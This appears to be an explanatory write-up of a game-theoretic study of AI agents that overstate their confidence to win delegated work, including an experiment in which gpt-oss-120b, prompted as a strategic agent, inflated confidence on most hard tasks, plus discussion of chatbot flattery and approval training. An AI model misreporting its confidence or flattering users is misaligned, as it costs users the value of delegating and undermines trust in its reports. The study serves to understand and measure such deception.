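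A user who gets a bad result from an AI agent often can't tell whether the agent lied about its chances of success or was unlucky. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem in two rounds. In each round, a user can do a task alone, which always works and leaves a net gain of 0.5, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.1. A delegated task is worth 1 if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. Delegating is therefore better when the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

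The agent knows whether a task is easy for it, with an 85 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 per cent chance. It then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent cares only about its fees. Agents of both kinds can be either able, finding 80 per cent of tasks easy, or weak, finding only 20 per cent easy. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or able, and sees how well it does on a task only after delegating it.

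Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium here. If users expected every agent to be honest, they would blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation. In the second round, it has no reason to protect its reputation because there are no future fees.

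How often a strategic agent inflates its confidence in the first round depends on what a failure would do to the user's trust. Arghal and colleagues find three possibilities when the user delegates only after reports of high confidence:

| The user's trust, if strategic agents always claim high confidence | What a strategic agent claims on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Survives a failure | Always high confidence |
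| Survives a success but not a failure | Always high confidence if the present fee matters more than 0.85 times as much as the next one; otherwise only sometimes |
| Doesn't survive either | Always high confidence if the present fee matters more than the next one; otherwise only sometimes |

An agent with an excellent reputation can thus be the least honest, because it can afford to fail.

Suppose a user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or weak. Even if strategic agents always claim high confidence, two-thirds of high-confidence claims are about easy tasks. The chance of success after such a claim is 62 per cent, so the user delegates. But one failure cuts the user's confidence in the agent's honesty from 50 to 13 per cent, and the user won't delegate again.

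A strategic agent that cares mainly about the next fee therefore sometimes admits that a task is hard, but in equilibrium it still claims high confidence on about 65 per cent of hard tasks. Admitting difficulty makes an agent look honest but also weak, since weak agents face more hard tasks. If strategic agents admitted difficulty more often, doing so would be weaker evidence of honesty and would no longer make up for the apparent weakness.

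Strategic agents can also understate their confidence, but only if users treat low confidence as a better sign than high confidence. The agent then reports low confidence on easy tasks to get the work. It also reports high confidence on some hard tasks, so that the user keeps them and never sees the agent fail. Honest agents still report high confidence on easy tasks, so users can interpret reports this way only if they think fewer than half of agents are honest.

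### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, play the agent. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, gave the model its true chance of success and told it that it was a strategic, able agent. They varied the user's beliefs and the importance of the second round, and collected 3,999 valid answers. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had only a 15 per cent chance of completing, and on 98 per cent of the easy ones.

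The model inflated its confidence less than the theory predicts, claiming high confidence on hard tasks 72 per cent of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always do so. Its stated predictions help explain the gap. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68 per cent on average. It also predicted that it would lose future work in cases where its reputation was safe.

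The 56 per cent figure depends on the prompt's wording. Across five versions, the rate ranged from 56 to 86 per cent. All five prompts gave the model a reason to mislead, so the experiment shows how the model behaves when it has such a reason, but not how often approval training creates one.

In another experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering real multiple-choice maths questions correctly. It answered each question twice, once with no mention of the game and once as an agent in it.

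| | Without the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when stating at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| How much more confident it was when right than when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

In the game, the model stated exactly 100 per cent confidence in more than half of its answers, so many right and wrong answers came with the same report. This is partial pooling. Even a reader who knew that the model exaggerated couldn't tell these answers apart by their stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy fell, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed whatever the reason.

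### What inflated confidence costs the user

Arghal and colleagues measured the 56 per cent, but they calculated the resulting losses from the model of the two-round game because no users took part in these experiments. The calculation combines the measured reporting rates with the theory's user, who updates by Bayes' rule, and assumes that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round.

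A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what they would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how strategic agents report and how common each kind of agent is would still lose about 48 per cent of those gains, which is 71 per cent of the first user's loss. The other 20 percentage points are lost only by users who trust reports too much.

A simplified one-round example shows why knowing how the agent reports helps so little. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and every agent reports at the rates measured for gpt-oss-120b. An honest agent would raise the user's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.625. When these agents report high confidence, the chance of success is 59.6 per cent, just below the 60 per cent needed to justify delegating. Users who believe the reports get an average of 0.497, while those who know the reporting rates stop delegating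 and get 0.5. The reports are still informative, since low confidence nearly always means a hard task, but they have no value because no report would change what a well-informed user does.

A larger share of able agents reduces the harm but does not remove it. If all agents are strategic, users who believe the reports do worse than they would with no agent unless at least 64 per cent of the agents are able. Even when every agent is able, these users lose 36 per cent of the possible gains.

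These figures are rough. The most misleading version of the prompt raised the overall loss from 68 to 85 per cent. The calculation may also overstate the loss, because it assumes that weak agents inflate as often as able ones, whereas a smaller test found that they did so 11 percentage points less often. It also leaves out ways real users could protect themselves, such as delegating a task just to test the agent or inspecting the work before relying on it. A programmer with a good set of tests could recover some of the loss that the calculation treats as permanent.

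### Whether chatbots have a reputation to lose

Most of these theories assume that listeners learn how things turned out, which chatbot users often don't. Even those who do may see too few cases to judge the chatbot's reliability. Suppose only 60 per cent of the business plans that a chatbot praises are sound. Someone who acts on three of them has a 22 per cent chance of seeing all three succeed, and may then conclude that the chatbot is very reliable.

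Users could learn much more by pooling their experience, since they all consult the same model. If 100 people each reported how three plans turned out, the combined success rate would typically be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate. A public rating based on such reports would resemble Best and Quigley's summary for online sellers, but it would leave out the good plans that people dropped on the chatbot's advice. As in the Confidence Game, an adviser could protect its record by discouraging people whenever it was unsure.

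Feedback changes how people treat an AI's advice. Arghal and colleagues describe a 180-person pilot study by Doula and colleagues that showed people after each item whether the assistant had been right and gave them a score for their own decisions. Participants checked more of the assistant's recommendations, and their blind acceptance of wrong ones fell by roughly half. The assistant's behaviour was fixed, so the study doesn't show whether more careful users would make an assistant more honest.

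Users' first impressions may reward the wrong behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them, and Liang and colleagues' shoppers lowered their ratings of a misleading chatbot only after learning what they had bought. But people who intend to return may not do so. A better test would follow real users for several months, tell a random half of them how the chatbot's past advice had turned out, and compare how many in each group kept using it.

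Developers replace models often, but they still have their own reputations to protect. This can push them to fix an obvious fault quickly, as when OpenAI began to withdraw a GPT-4o update after three days. Reputation protects users much less against bad advice that sounds plausible, because they may never trace its effects back to the chatbot.

The developer's concern for its reputation also has to be reflected in how the model is trained. Ordinary approval training scores each answer by itself, so an answer the user approves of now gets a high score even if it later costs the user's trust. A developer could instead reward a model for keeping its users over many months. This would favour accuracy if users stayed because the advice worked, but more flattery if they stayed because they enjoyed the praise.

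An assistant that remembers past conversations could strengthen either effect. It could ask a user how last year's plan turned out, which would give the developer the outcomes that reputation depends on. It would also know the user's opinions better, so it could more easily repeat them, as Prendergast's yes-men do.
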